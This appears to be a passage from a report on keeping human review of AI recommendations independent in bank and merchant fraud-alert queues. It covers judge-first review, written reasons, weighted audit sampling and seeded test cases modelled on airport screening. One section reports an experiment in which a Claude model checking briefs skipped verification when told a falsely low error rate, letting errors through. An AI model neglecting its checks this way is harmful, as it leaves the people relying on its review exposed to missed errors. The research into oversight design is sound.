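Reviewers who know that a recommendation is coming can click "close" without reading the alert and wait for the AI to correct them. The log would then contain many first decisions that involved no judgment. One remedy is to score both the first and final decisions on cases with known answers. Another is to withhold the recommendation on a random share of alerts without telling reviewers which ones. If first decisions are worse than decisions on the withheld alerts, reviewers are probably putting too little effort into them. If the share is only 5%, though, reviewers can still correct a careless click after seeing the recommendation 19 times out of 20, so the comparison is better at detecting the problem than at preventing it.

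Tsuchiya and Baba made participants pick out the facts that the AI had highlighted before they could continue. A bank could ask reviewers for a fact from the records before it accepts their first decision. The study didn't test whether such a check makes first answers more careful, and none of the experiments above tested the other two remedies.

Reviewers who decide first may instead defend their answer against good advice. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. Reviewers do have some reason to trust the AI less when they disagree with it. In the invented queue, the AI's proposal to close an alert is wrong 0.6% of the time overall but 8% of the time when a good reviewer wants to escalate.

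People can still rely too much on AI after committing to an answer. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had all recorded a prediction, yet they relied too much on the advice when several AIs agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Reviewers who commit first may therefore give the AI's advice too little weight or too much. The simplest remedy is to have someone who hasn't committed to an answer settle the disagreements. Managers should also avoid treating a changed decision as a mistake, or reviewers will stop changing their decisions. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiments described here did not test them.

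Finally, reviewers may work out the AI's recommendation before they see it. A payment's presence in the merchant's queue reveals little, because most payments there have scores in the same band. Rank and labels reveal more. As with hidden scores, the remedy is to remove the labels and shuffle the alerts. If the firm shuffles only alerts with similar deadlines, urgent ones still come first.

None of the studies above tested this remedy either, but a firm can easily test it by asking reviewers to guess the recommendation from the queue screen before they open the alert. If they are right more often than they would be by always guessing the most common recommendation, something on the screen is still revealing the answer.

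## Requiring written reasons

Judge-first review records what a reviewer decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, but not why. A firm can also require a written reason, hoping that people who expect to defend a decision will examine the evidence more closely. Whether this works depends largely on which decisions need a reason and who writes it.

### How a duty to explain should work

In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer whose reading cost C is 0.03 doesn't read an alert that the AI recommends closing, because the chance p that it is suspicious is only about 0.6%. Suppose a manager now asks reviewers to explain a random share q of their decisions, and anyone who hasn't read the file fails to do so and loses F. Reading is then worthwhile if

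p + (q × F) > C.

If F is 0.5, half the value of a correct decision, asking about 5% of decisions is just enough (0.006 + 0.025 = 0.031).

This is process accountability, in which reviewers answer for how they reached a decision, even a correct one. Outcome accountability, in which they answer only for whether the decision was right, gives them much less reason to read in this example, because the AI is nearly always right. Even if the bank discovered every error, F would have to be about 4, eight times as high.

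A bank discovers few of its errors on money-laundering alerts, so it has to rely mainly on process. A card merchant learns more about outcomes, but mostly about the frauds it approved. Reviewers who are held accountable only for known errors would therefore have a reason to decline too many orders.

### What the accountability experiments found

The experiments come from aviation, military tasks, hiring and performance ratings, not from finance. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students in a flight simulator without any special accountability. They tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that told them when to act. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments never were. On average, they still followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to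 announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added accountability to this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins counts this among the experiments in which accountability improved performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on how accountability works in today's technology.

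Two smaller experiments support this. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task with 52 students. Only those who weren't accountable made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) studied 40 people working with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time, which may mean they thought harder.

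The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making some pilots more accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable anyway did check the automation more, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Financial reviewers also already have professional duties, so another form may add little.

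Reminding people of their responsibility doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who read that the system could make errors checked its output more, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. *Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, and the experiment tested only responsibility. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a banner that reads "You are responsible for this decision", but not against requiring an explanation.

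Direct comparisons of process and outcome accountability don't settle which is better. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant effect of either on judgments of people's moral character. In the hiring experiment in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, a form of outcome accountability prevented discrimination against women and African-American applicants but created a bias against white men. The people choosing applicants also felt less trusted. Similarly, a bank that judged reviewers only on missed launderers could end up with fewer misses but more innocent customers wrongly flagged.

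### Knowing what the manager wants to hear

An explanation is also less useful if the reviewer knows what its reader believes. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on this problem. Accountable people thought more carefully when they didn't know their audience's view. When they knew it, they moved towards it and could also become more likely to rationalise an earlier decision.

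In an experiment reported in *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward for accuracy. Raters who expected feedback and also knew that the supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly gave harsher ratings, which were less accurate on one measure. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise a similar concern about managers who rely on algorithms, since anticipating someone else's preferences can lead to worse decisions.

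If reviewers know that their manager trusts the AI, agreeing with it is the easiest decision to defend. Managers should therefore question agreements as well as overrides, and avoid showing in advance which answer they prefer.

### When only overrides need a reason

Asking for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI saves a lot of writing, because overrides are rare. But it makes agreeing the easier choice, particularly for a reviewer who is unsure.

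Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of unequal effort on 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. In each of ten tables, they either accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. They randomly varied three conditions:

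- whether workers who flagged a figure also had to type the correct one
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task

The results cover the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

| Condition | Wrong figures accepted | Correct figures flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
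| Had to type the correct figure | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without typing |
| First three figures wrong | No clear change | Slightly more, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| Bonus available | No clear change | Slightly more | No improvement |

Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the AI's errors. They also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was two points higher, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

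A bank could easily mistake the same pattern for an improvement. In the earlier judge-first example, the independent reviewer disagreed with the AI's recommendation to close 490 alerts, of which 40 were suspicious and 450 harmless. Suppose that having to justify overrides leads the reviewer to drop a tenth of the disagreements in each group. The number of correct decisions rises by 41, because 45 fewer harmless alerts are escalated and only four more suspicious ones are closed. Accuracy and speed both improve, but the number of suspicious alerts that both the AI and the reviewer miss rises from 10 to 14.

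Typing a figure differs from writing a reason, however, because workers had to find the right answer to type it, while a reviewer can justify an override with a stock phrase. Beck and colleagues leave open whether loan officers would respond the same way if they had to justify rejecting an AI's advice. The task was also short, and the burden might matter more after a long day of alerts.

Other results from the experiment suggest that workers would miss some errors however much effort a rule required of them. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can't teach them laundering methods they don't know.

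Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. In a bank, the reviewer could register a disagreement with one click, and a colleague could investigate and write it up. Alternatively, the firm could require the same kind of short reason whether the reviewer agreed or disagreed, either for every decision or for a random share. If the share is random, the request should appear only after the system has locked the decision, so that reviewers can't avoid it by agreeing. The experiment didn't test any of these remedies.

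Closing an alert also has to take as much effort as escalating it. In the United States, filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) involves writing a narrative, but the law doesn't require the bank to document a decision not to file. Reviewers may therefore take on more writing when they reject a recommendation to close an alert and avoid it when they reject a recommendation to escalate, which favours closing the alert in both cases.

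### One alert, four kinds of reason

The alert about the ten cash deposits can illustrate what different forms of justification reveal. As before, the AI's note puts the cash down to a market stall and omits the transfer abroad, here of $28,000. One reviewer reads only the note and closes the alert. Another opens the account statement and escalates. They might enter the following:

| Form of reason | Reviewer who read only the note | Reviewer who opened the statement |
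|---|---|---|
| Tick-box code | "Consistent with business" | "Unexplained activity" |
| Free text | "Cash deposits fit the customer's market stall." | "The stall may explain the cash but not the transfer." |
| Two facts that decided the case | Ten deposits of $3,000; customer runs a market stall | $28,000 sent abroad the next day; no foreign suppliers on file |
| Strongest fact against the decision | "None" | Customer's profile lists a cash business |

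A code is quick to enter and easy to count, but it shows almost nothing about what the reviewer read. Free text can show more, although the reviewer can just paraphrase the AI's note. Asking for two facts makes the reviewer choose what mattered, and a manager can check both against the records. The first reviewer's facts would pass that check because they are true, so the manager would still have to notice that the transfer is missing.

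The strongest contrary fact is the most useful of the four because the first reviewer can't find it in a one-sided note. A false answer of "None" is also easy to disprove by opening the statement. But many alerts are plainly harmless, so the firm has to accept "None" when it is true, or reviewers will fill the field with something trivial.

None of the experiments described here compared these forms. The closest evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues' study of a writing task, in which asking people what an AI's plan assumed reduced over-reliance. For alerts that need more than a code, a firm could sensibly start by asking for two facts that support the decision and the strongest fact against it, then test this form on cases where it knows the answer.

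A longer note can still be a restatement of the recommendation. This one adds nothing to the AI's draft:

> Customer made ten cash deposits of $3,000. Customer operates a market stall. Activity is consistent with a cash-based business. No further action.

The second reviewer's note might read:

> The stall could explain the cash, but not the $28,000 sent abroad the next day. I found no foreign suppliers on file and no earlier transfers to that account. An invoice for stock would change my view.

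The second note includes a fact that the AI's draft left out, and records what the reviewer checked and what would change the decision. But restating the draft doesn't prove that a reviewer failed to think, because an independent reviewer may have nothing to add to a complete and correct draft. Notes are most informative on cases where the draft lacks a decisive fact, because the firm can count how many reviewers mention that fact.

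### When the AI drafts the note

Before language models, a specific and coherent note was some evidence that the reviewer had done the work, because it was hard to write one without reading the file. A model can now write such a note in seconds for either decision, citing the market stall to justify closing the alert or structuring to justify escalating it. It can also supply the strongest contrary fact, since the system Torres and colleagues built already lists contradicting evidence separately.

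Even if every decision needs a written reason, agreeing with the AI can again take less effort than disagreeing if the AI drafts the notes. A reviewer who agrees only has to sign the AI's note, while one who disagrees has to write a new one. The AI could instead draft a note for whichever disposition the reviewer chose, which would make both equally easy, but the note would then be even weaker evidence of the reviewer's own thinking.

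Reviewers may not realise how little they have checked, and having something at stake may not help. In the second film experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100 if they had access to the AI's mostly wrong answers and 38 if they didn't. Payment made people without AI more confident but didn't significantly change the confidence of those with it. The experiment used film trivia, so it is only indirect evidence on case notes, but it suggests that a reviewer could confidently sign a wrong draft.

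A bank can more easily justify using AI to draft a SAR narrative if it keeps the narrative separate from the record of the decision. The narrative explains the suspicion to investigators, who benefit from clear writing whoever produced it. The decision record should contain the reviewer's own reasons, even if only in two lines. The reviewer still has to check the narrative, because an investigator may mistake an error in it for fact.

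### Reasons that are harder to fake

A firm could have the reviewer enter the two deciding facts before the AI's draft appears, then lock those entries, much as judge-first review locks the first decision. The AI would then write the note around those facts and separately list any others it rated as important. If the reviewer entered the transfer abroad and the AI's evidence didn't include it, the firm would also find a fault in the retrieval step. The experiments on cognitive forcing give some support for recording a decision first, but they didn't test recording reasons first.

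A firm can also ask reviewers to link each fact in their reasons to the record that contains it. Reviewers have to create the links themselves, because an AI can add convincing citations to a note that nobody has checked. The firm can then compare the links with the log of opened records. If a reviewer cites an account statement without having opened it, the fact probably came from the AI's draft. This would catch some copied reasons, but the studies described here don't show whether it makes reviewers read more carefully.

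A manager could also ask reviewers to explain a random sample of their cases aloud, without the note in front of them. For the ten deposits, the manager could ask "What happened to the money next?", which a reviewer who had read only the draft couldn't answer. The closest evidence comes from the accountability experiments, in which some participants expected to explain themselves, but the results were mixed and none of the tasks involved financial cases. The conversation should take place on the same day as the review, because even a reviewer who read the file carefully may forget it after handling dozens of similar alerts.

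## Sampling decisions to find out whether review is independent

Written reasons can show how a reviewer reached one decision, but a firm also needs to know how often its reviewers accept the AI's mistakes. To find out, it has to recheck a sample of finished decisions, including some where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The override rate is the share of decisions in which the reviewer departed from the recommendation. A firm can read it straight from its logs, but a low rate fits both an accurate AI and an inattentive reviewer. Suppose two teams each decide 10,000 alerts and each override 100 recommendations, always correctly:

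| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 400 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

A low override rate can come from a team that catches every mistake of a very accurate AI, or from one that catches one in five mistakes of a weaker AI. A high override rate would also prove little about whether review is independent, because a reviewer who overrides at random produces one too.

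The override rate can fall without the AI improving. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. People followed the AI's advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time in either case. A bank that added "transaction model and customer profile agree" to its review screen might see overrides fall for the same reason.

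Researchers use such figures too. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A useful measure has to combine what the reviewer did with whether the AI was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
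|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed | A: correct acceptance | B: over-reliance |
| Reviewer overrode | C: under-reliance | D: correct override |

If A to D stand for the number of cases in each cell, then:

- Override rate = (C + D) ÷ all decisions
- Over-reliance rate = B ÷ (B + D), the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted
- Under-reliance rate = C ÷ (A + C), the share of correct recommendations that reviewers rejected
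- Override accuracy = D ÷ (C + D), the share of overrides that were right

The over-reliance rate matters most for independence, because it covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong. It is also the hardest to measure, because the mistakes reviewers accepted are mixed in with thousands of correct agreements.

The table assumes only two possible dispositions. If reviewers can approve, decline or escalate, they can override a wrong disposition and choose another wrong one, so the firm should count those cases separately.

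A firm that uses judge-first review can calculate two more rates. Raees and Papangelis found these rates in about half of the studies. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that the reviewer corrected after seeing correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first decisions that the reviewer kept after seeing wrong advice. In the earlier example of 200 alerts, reviewers corrected 20 of 32 wrong first decisions (63%) and kept 18 of 24 correct ones (75%).

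These two rates exclude cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. This avoids counting lucky agreement as good judgment, but it also leaves out the 16 alerts that both got wrong. A firm could therefore score well on both rates and still let many suspicious cases through.

### Drawing the sample

To find mistakes of both kinds, a firm can sample disagreements and agreements separately:

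1. The firm divides the period's decisions into those that matched the recommendation and those that didn't.
2. Software draws a random sample from each group after the decisions are final, so that reviewers can't take extra care with the sampled cases and managers can't choose convenient ones.
3. Second reviewers receive the sampled cases in mixed order. They see the original records, but not the recommendation, the AI's draft note, the first reviewer's decision or the group each case came from.
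4. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague settles the case. The colleague reads both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them or which decision matched the AI's.
5. The firm scales up the errors found in each group:

Estimated errors = errors found × (decisions in the group ÷ decisions rechecked).

Suppose a firm made 10,000 decisions, of which 300 were disagreements. It rechecks all 300 disagreements and 400 of the 9,700 agreements:

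| | Decisions | Rechecked | Reviewer errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 300 | 300 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Agreements | 9,700 | 400 | 4 | 24.25 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 64 | | 157 |

Without the weights, 64 errors in 700 rechecked cases would give an estimated error rate of 9.1% for the whole queue, instead of 1.6%. The unweighted figure is too high because the firm rechecked every disagreement but only one in 24 agreements.

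If the firm had sampled only disagreements, it would have found 60 errors and missed those among the agreements, which are probably the larger group. The estimate for the agreements rests on only four errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 26 to 246, so they could still be the smaller group.

With only two possible dispositions, the results fill in the four outcomes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
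|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed | 9,603 | 97 |
| Reviewer overrode | 60 | 240 |

The AI was therefore wrong about 337 times, and reviewers accepted about 97 of those recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 29%. The firm knows its 3% override rate exactly, but given the interval for the 97, the over-reliance rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 51%. If the firm rechecked four times as many agreements and found 16 errors, the interval for the 97 would narrow to about 55 to 158.

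Even if the firm finds no errors in its sample, the decisions it did not recheck could still contain some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n rechecked decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. If the firm rechecks 400 decisions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.75%. There could still be up to about 73 errors among the 9,700 agreements, more than the 60 the firm found among the disagreements.

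A firm can learn more from the same number of rechecks by dividing the agreements further. Most rechecks should go to agreements to close an alert, because closing usually ends the matter, whereas an escalated alert is reviewed again anyway. The firm might also sample more heavily from newly opened accounts or complex businesses. It then needs to weight each group separately and recheck some cases in every group, because it can't estimate errors in a group it never samples.

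This method covers only cases that reached a reviewer. To look for suspicious activity that never raised an alert, a bank has to test transactions below its alert thresholds, as U.S. Bank did.

### When the right answer is uncertain

Blind second reviewers may also be wrong, which matters most when errors are rare. If they wrongly dispute 2% of correct decisions, they would raise about eight false disputes in the sample of 400 agreements, which contains only four real errors. Without a colleague to settle the disputes, the firm could estimate nearly 300 errors instead of 97.

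Settling disputes does not catch mistakes that the second reviewer also makes, because they cause no dispute. Second reviewers are likely to miss some errors among the agreements, since these have already got past both the AI and one person. If they miss half, the four errors they find represent eight, and the estimate rises from 97 to 194.

The decision to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) is partly subjective, so competent reviewers may reasonably differ on some alerts even after a thorough review. The senior colleague could therefore label each decision "correct", "wrong" or "defensible either way". If the 400 agreements included four clear errors and eight decisions that were defensible either way, the firm could report an error rate of 1% to 3%, depending on how it counts those eight.

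The firm should also check how consistent its second reviewers are by giving some cases to two of them. Here too, simple agreement is misleading. Two people who each escalate 5% of alerts at random will agree on 90.5% of alerts, because both usually close them. A better measure is how often both reviewers escalate an alert that at least one of them escalates. For the two random reviewers, that is under 3%.

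When two second reviewers check the same cases, their results can also be used to estimate roughly how many errors both missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a sample and reviewer B finds 10, eight of them the same. B found two-thirds of the errors that A found. If B finds two-thirds of all errors, B's 10 imply a total of 15. Together the two found 14, so about one remains.

This calculation assumes that the two miss errors independently. If both were trained to look for structuring and neither knows a newer laundering method, the true number could be much higher. For example, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. More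 reviewers of the same kind might never have found them.

In an alert queue, a second reviewer who works from evidence the AI selected will miss whatever the AI left out, even if its recommendation is hidden. Second reviewers should therefore search the original records themselves. Ideally, some reviewers should come from another team or have experience with different types of crime.

An imperfect audit is more useful for comparing error rates than for estimating total errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that if an audit misses the same share of errors with and without AI assistance, it makes the difference look smaller but can't create one. But an audit that catches some kinds of error more reliably than others can create a false difference.

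### Seeded cases: the example of airport screening

A firm can also avoid the uncertainty by using seeded cases, whose answers it already knows. Airports test baggage screeners this way. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

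In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests at a European airport, involving 728 officers over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. It took the threats from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

The resulting score is the hit rate, the share of fictional threats that the officer detects. It doesn't measure false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would score 100%. The airport couldn't easily measure false alarms separately, because officers also stop bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

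One officer may by chance receive easier images than another, so a short test is unreliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the officer. Over the whole period, that took an average of 214 tests. A standard formula predicted the gain from a longer test well:

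New reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability),

where k is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to about 0.82.

A bank should probably be slow to judge individual reviewers by their results on seeded cases. A money-laundering reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert and works seven hours a day handles 28 alerts. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, that reviewer would see fewer than one seeded case a day and need about six months to complete 100. Even then, a reviewer who caught 80 of them could have a true detection rate between about 71% and 87%. Pooled results for a whole team would be useful much sooner.

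Performance on fictional threats predicts performance on real objects. Buser and colleagues compared officers' hit rates on fictional threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found 79% of the items. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But officers detected fictional threats more often than real objects, so the hit rate was better for ranking officers than for predicting how many real threats they would catch.

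### How reviewers learn to spot test cases

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport officers to rate the realism of 600 X-ray images containing fictional threats. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because of a visual flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because they thought no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

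The visual flaws had little effect on scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers in a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They estimated that removing badly aligned threats would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, whereas excluding simple, uncluttered baggage lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A firm should worry at least as much about making test cases too easy as about making them look fake.

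Officers may also become familiar with the images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether officers had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the test images. As more officers approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart by their scores, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189.

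Reviewers could recognize an invented bank customer from other clues. The account might have no history before the test, the amounts might be too neat, or a web search might find no trace of the business. Reviewers also talk to one another, so a memorable test case will work only once or twice.

A bank can avoid most of these clues by building the test from a real, closed alert whose answer several experienced reviewers have agreed on. It can change the names and dates, then ask someone outside the team to try to pick out the test alert from ordinary ones. Some airports prepare complete images of bags in the same way, but this works only if officers can't see the real luggage. Banks have less of a problem with this because their reviewers rarely see the customer. The system must also intercept the decision on a test alert so that it doesn't lead anyone to file a report or block an account.

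To test independence, the seeded case also needs a recommendation. The bank could take the alert about the ten cash deposits, keep the transfer abroad in the account statement, and attach a note that omits the transfer and recommends closing the alert. Some seeded cases should carry correct recommendations, or reviewers will learn to reject the AI's advice whenever they recognise a test. Some should involve harmless activity, so the bank can also measure how often reviewers escalate unnecessarily.

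The bank can then measure the AI's influence by randomly assigning reviewers to see each seeded case with the wrong recommendation or with none. Suppose reviewers catch 160 of 200 suspicious cases (80%) without a recommendation and 100 of 200 (50%) with a wrong one. The wrong recommendation then lowered detection by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 39. This comparison separates the AI's influence from the difficulty of the cases, which blind second review alone can't do.

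The test should record the final disposition, because people don't always correct the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the instances with a planted error, barely more than the 17% for correct ones. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, so a bank that plants only large errors will overestimate how often its reviewers catch errors.

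### What happens when reviewers know the error rate

Once a firm has estimated how often its AI is wrong, it may want to tell reviewers the error rate or stop reviewing some cases. Lijo's October 2026 paper addresses both ideas, but its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not a person. The experiment used 540 sessions with Claude models.

The model checked short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' accounts. Each brief had at most one planted error, and the model could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

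When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it behaved almost exactly as this calculation suggests. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it checked every line in all of them. It rarely checked only some of the lines.

Lijo then gave the model drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it that the rate was 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the model checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, no errors got through. By the time values set in the experiment, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

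The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the damage came from not looking. The result fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which people check only when it seems worth the effort, but it isn't evidence about how people behave. Lijo's prompt spelled out the costs, and a human reviewer would seldom weigh them so precisely. The lesson applies most directly to banks that use one AI agent to check another. They shouldn't give the checking agent a reassuring accuracy figure from a different set of cases.

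### How many clean audits would justify skipping review?

Lijo also uses the rule of three to work out when a firm could stop checking. Checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it).

Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses the firm 600. The threshold is then 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that, the firm needs about 3 ÷ 0.0085 audits that find no errors, or 352 by the exact formula.

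In the experiment, the model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If these count as independent audits, its error rate was probably below 2.1%. The full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so review could have been skipped at those prices. Lijo concedes that treating the briefs as independent is generous, since they came from only 20 sets of accounts.

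The standard for dropping human review is much stricter when the AI might miss money laundering. Suppose a bank takes 15 minutes to find the problem in a wrongly closed alert and values catching it at 5,000 minutes, or about two weeks of work, after allowing for the effort of fixing it. The threshold is then 0.3%, which requires about 1,000 clean audits. In the invented queue from earlier sections, about 0.55% of the AI's recommendations to close are wrong. The chance of auditing 1,000 of them without finding an error is less than 1%, so the bank would almost certainly have to keep its reviewers.

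If auditors miss half of the errors, the bank needs about 2,000 clean audits instead of 1,000 to support the same claim. It should set the number in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the AI seem more reliable than it is. The result applies only to the version of the AI and the kind of alert that were audited. Launderers can change their methods the following week, so a bank that skips routine review should still audit a random share of closed alerts.

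### Feeding results back to reviewers and the model

Airport officers learn immediately whether they found a fictional threat. This feedback can motivate them and give them practice with objects they almost never see, which may offset the rare-target effect. But it can also teach officers what the tests look like. Buser and colleagues also mention a warning that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it contains no fictional threat.

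A bank doesn't need to give feedback so quickly. It could discuss a batch of missed cases each week, with the original records open, and include cases where a reviewer rightly rejected the AI's advice. As with warnings, a specific pattern, such as "the AI's notes often omit transfers made after the last cash deposit", is more useful than an overall accuracy figure.

If the bank does state an error rate, it should not understate it. In Lijo's theoretical model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including the later effects of missed errors. A reviewer who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that overstating the error rate is the safer mistake.

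Managers also have to avoid reading too much into small changes. If 400 rechecked agreements normally contain four errors, a month with eight may look as if the error rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce eight or more in about one month in 20. Combining several months gives a more reliable estimate, although a single serious miss deserves immediate investigation.

The same results can help improve the AI, provided that the bank trains it on the settled answers. If the bank uses reviewers' ordinary decisions instead, the model can learn to repeat their mistakes. The training data also need the sampling weights. In the worked example, disagreements make up 43% of the rechecked cases but only 3% of the queue, so an unweighted sample would heavily overrepresent them.

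The bank should keep some of the rechecked cases out of training and use them to test the next version of the model. It should also keep seeded cases out, because a model trained on test cases will appear more accurate than it is on real alerts.

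## Rotation, skill and incentives

Sampling can show that reviewers accept too many of the AI's mistakes, but the cause may be tiredness, habit or the way their manager judges them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an account in which good oversight requires four things: power to intervene, enough knowledge to spot a problem, control over one's own state, and the motivation to do the job properly. Exhausted reviewers lack control over their own state, and reviewers whose targets reward agreement with the AI may lack the motivation. Firms try to address both problems through rotation and incentives.

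### Four practices called rotation

| What changes | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The type of case a reviewer handles | Fatigue and monotony | Less practice with each type |
| The reviewer who handles a customer's next alert | Attachment to earlier conclusions | Lost knowledge of the customer, and time for the handover |
| Whether the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation | Loss of skill | Slower work, and no help from good recommendations |
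| Whether a person reviews alerts or checks colleagues' reviews | Shared habits | Extra training, and colleagues who judge one another |

There seems to be no published trial of any of these practices among financial reviewers, so the case for each depends on reasoning and evidence from other fields.

### Fatigue and the type of case

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a dial for two hours, and they missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half hour. Reading a customer's file is less monotonous than watching a dial, so reviewers' performance may decline more slowly.

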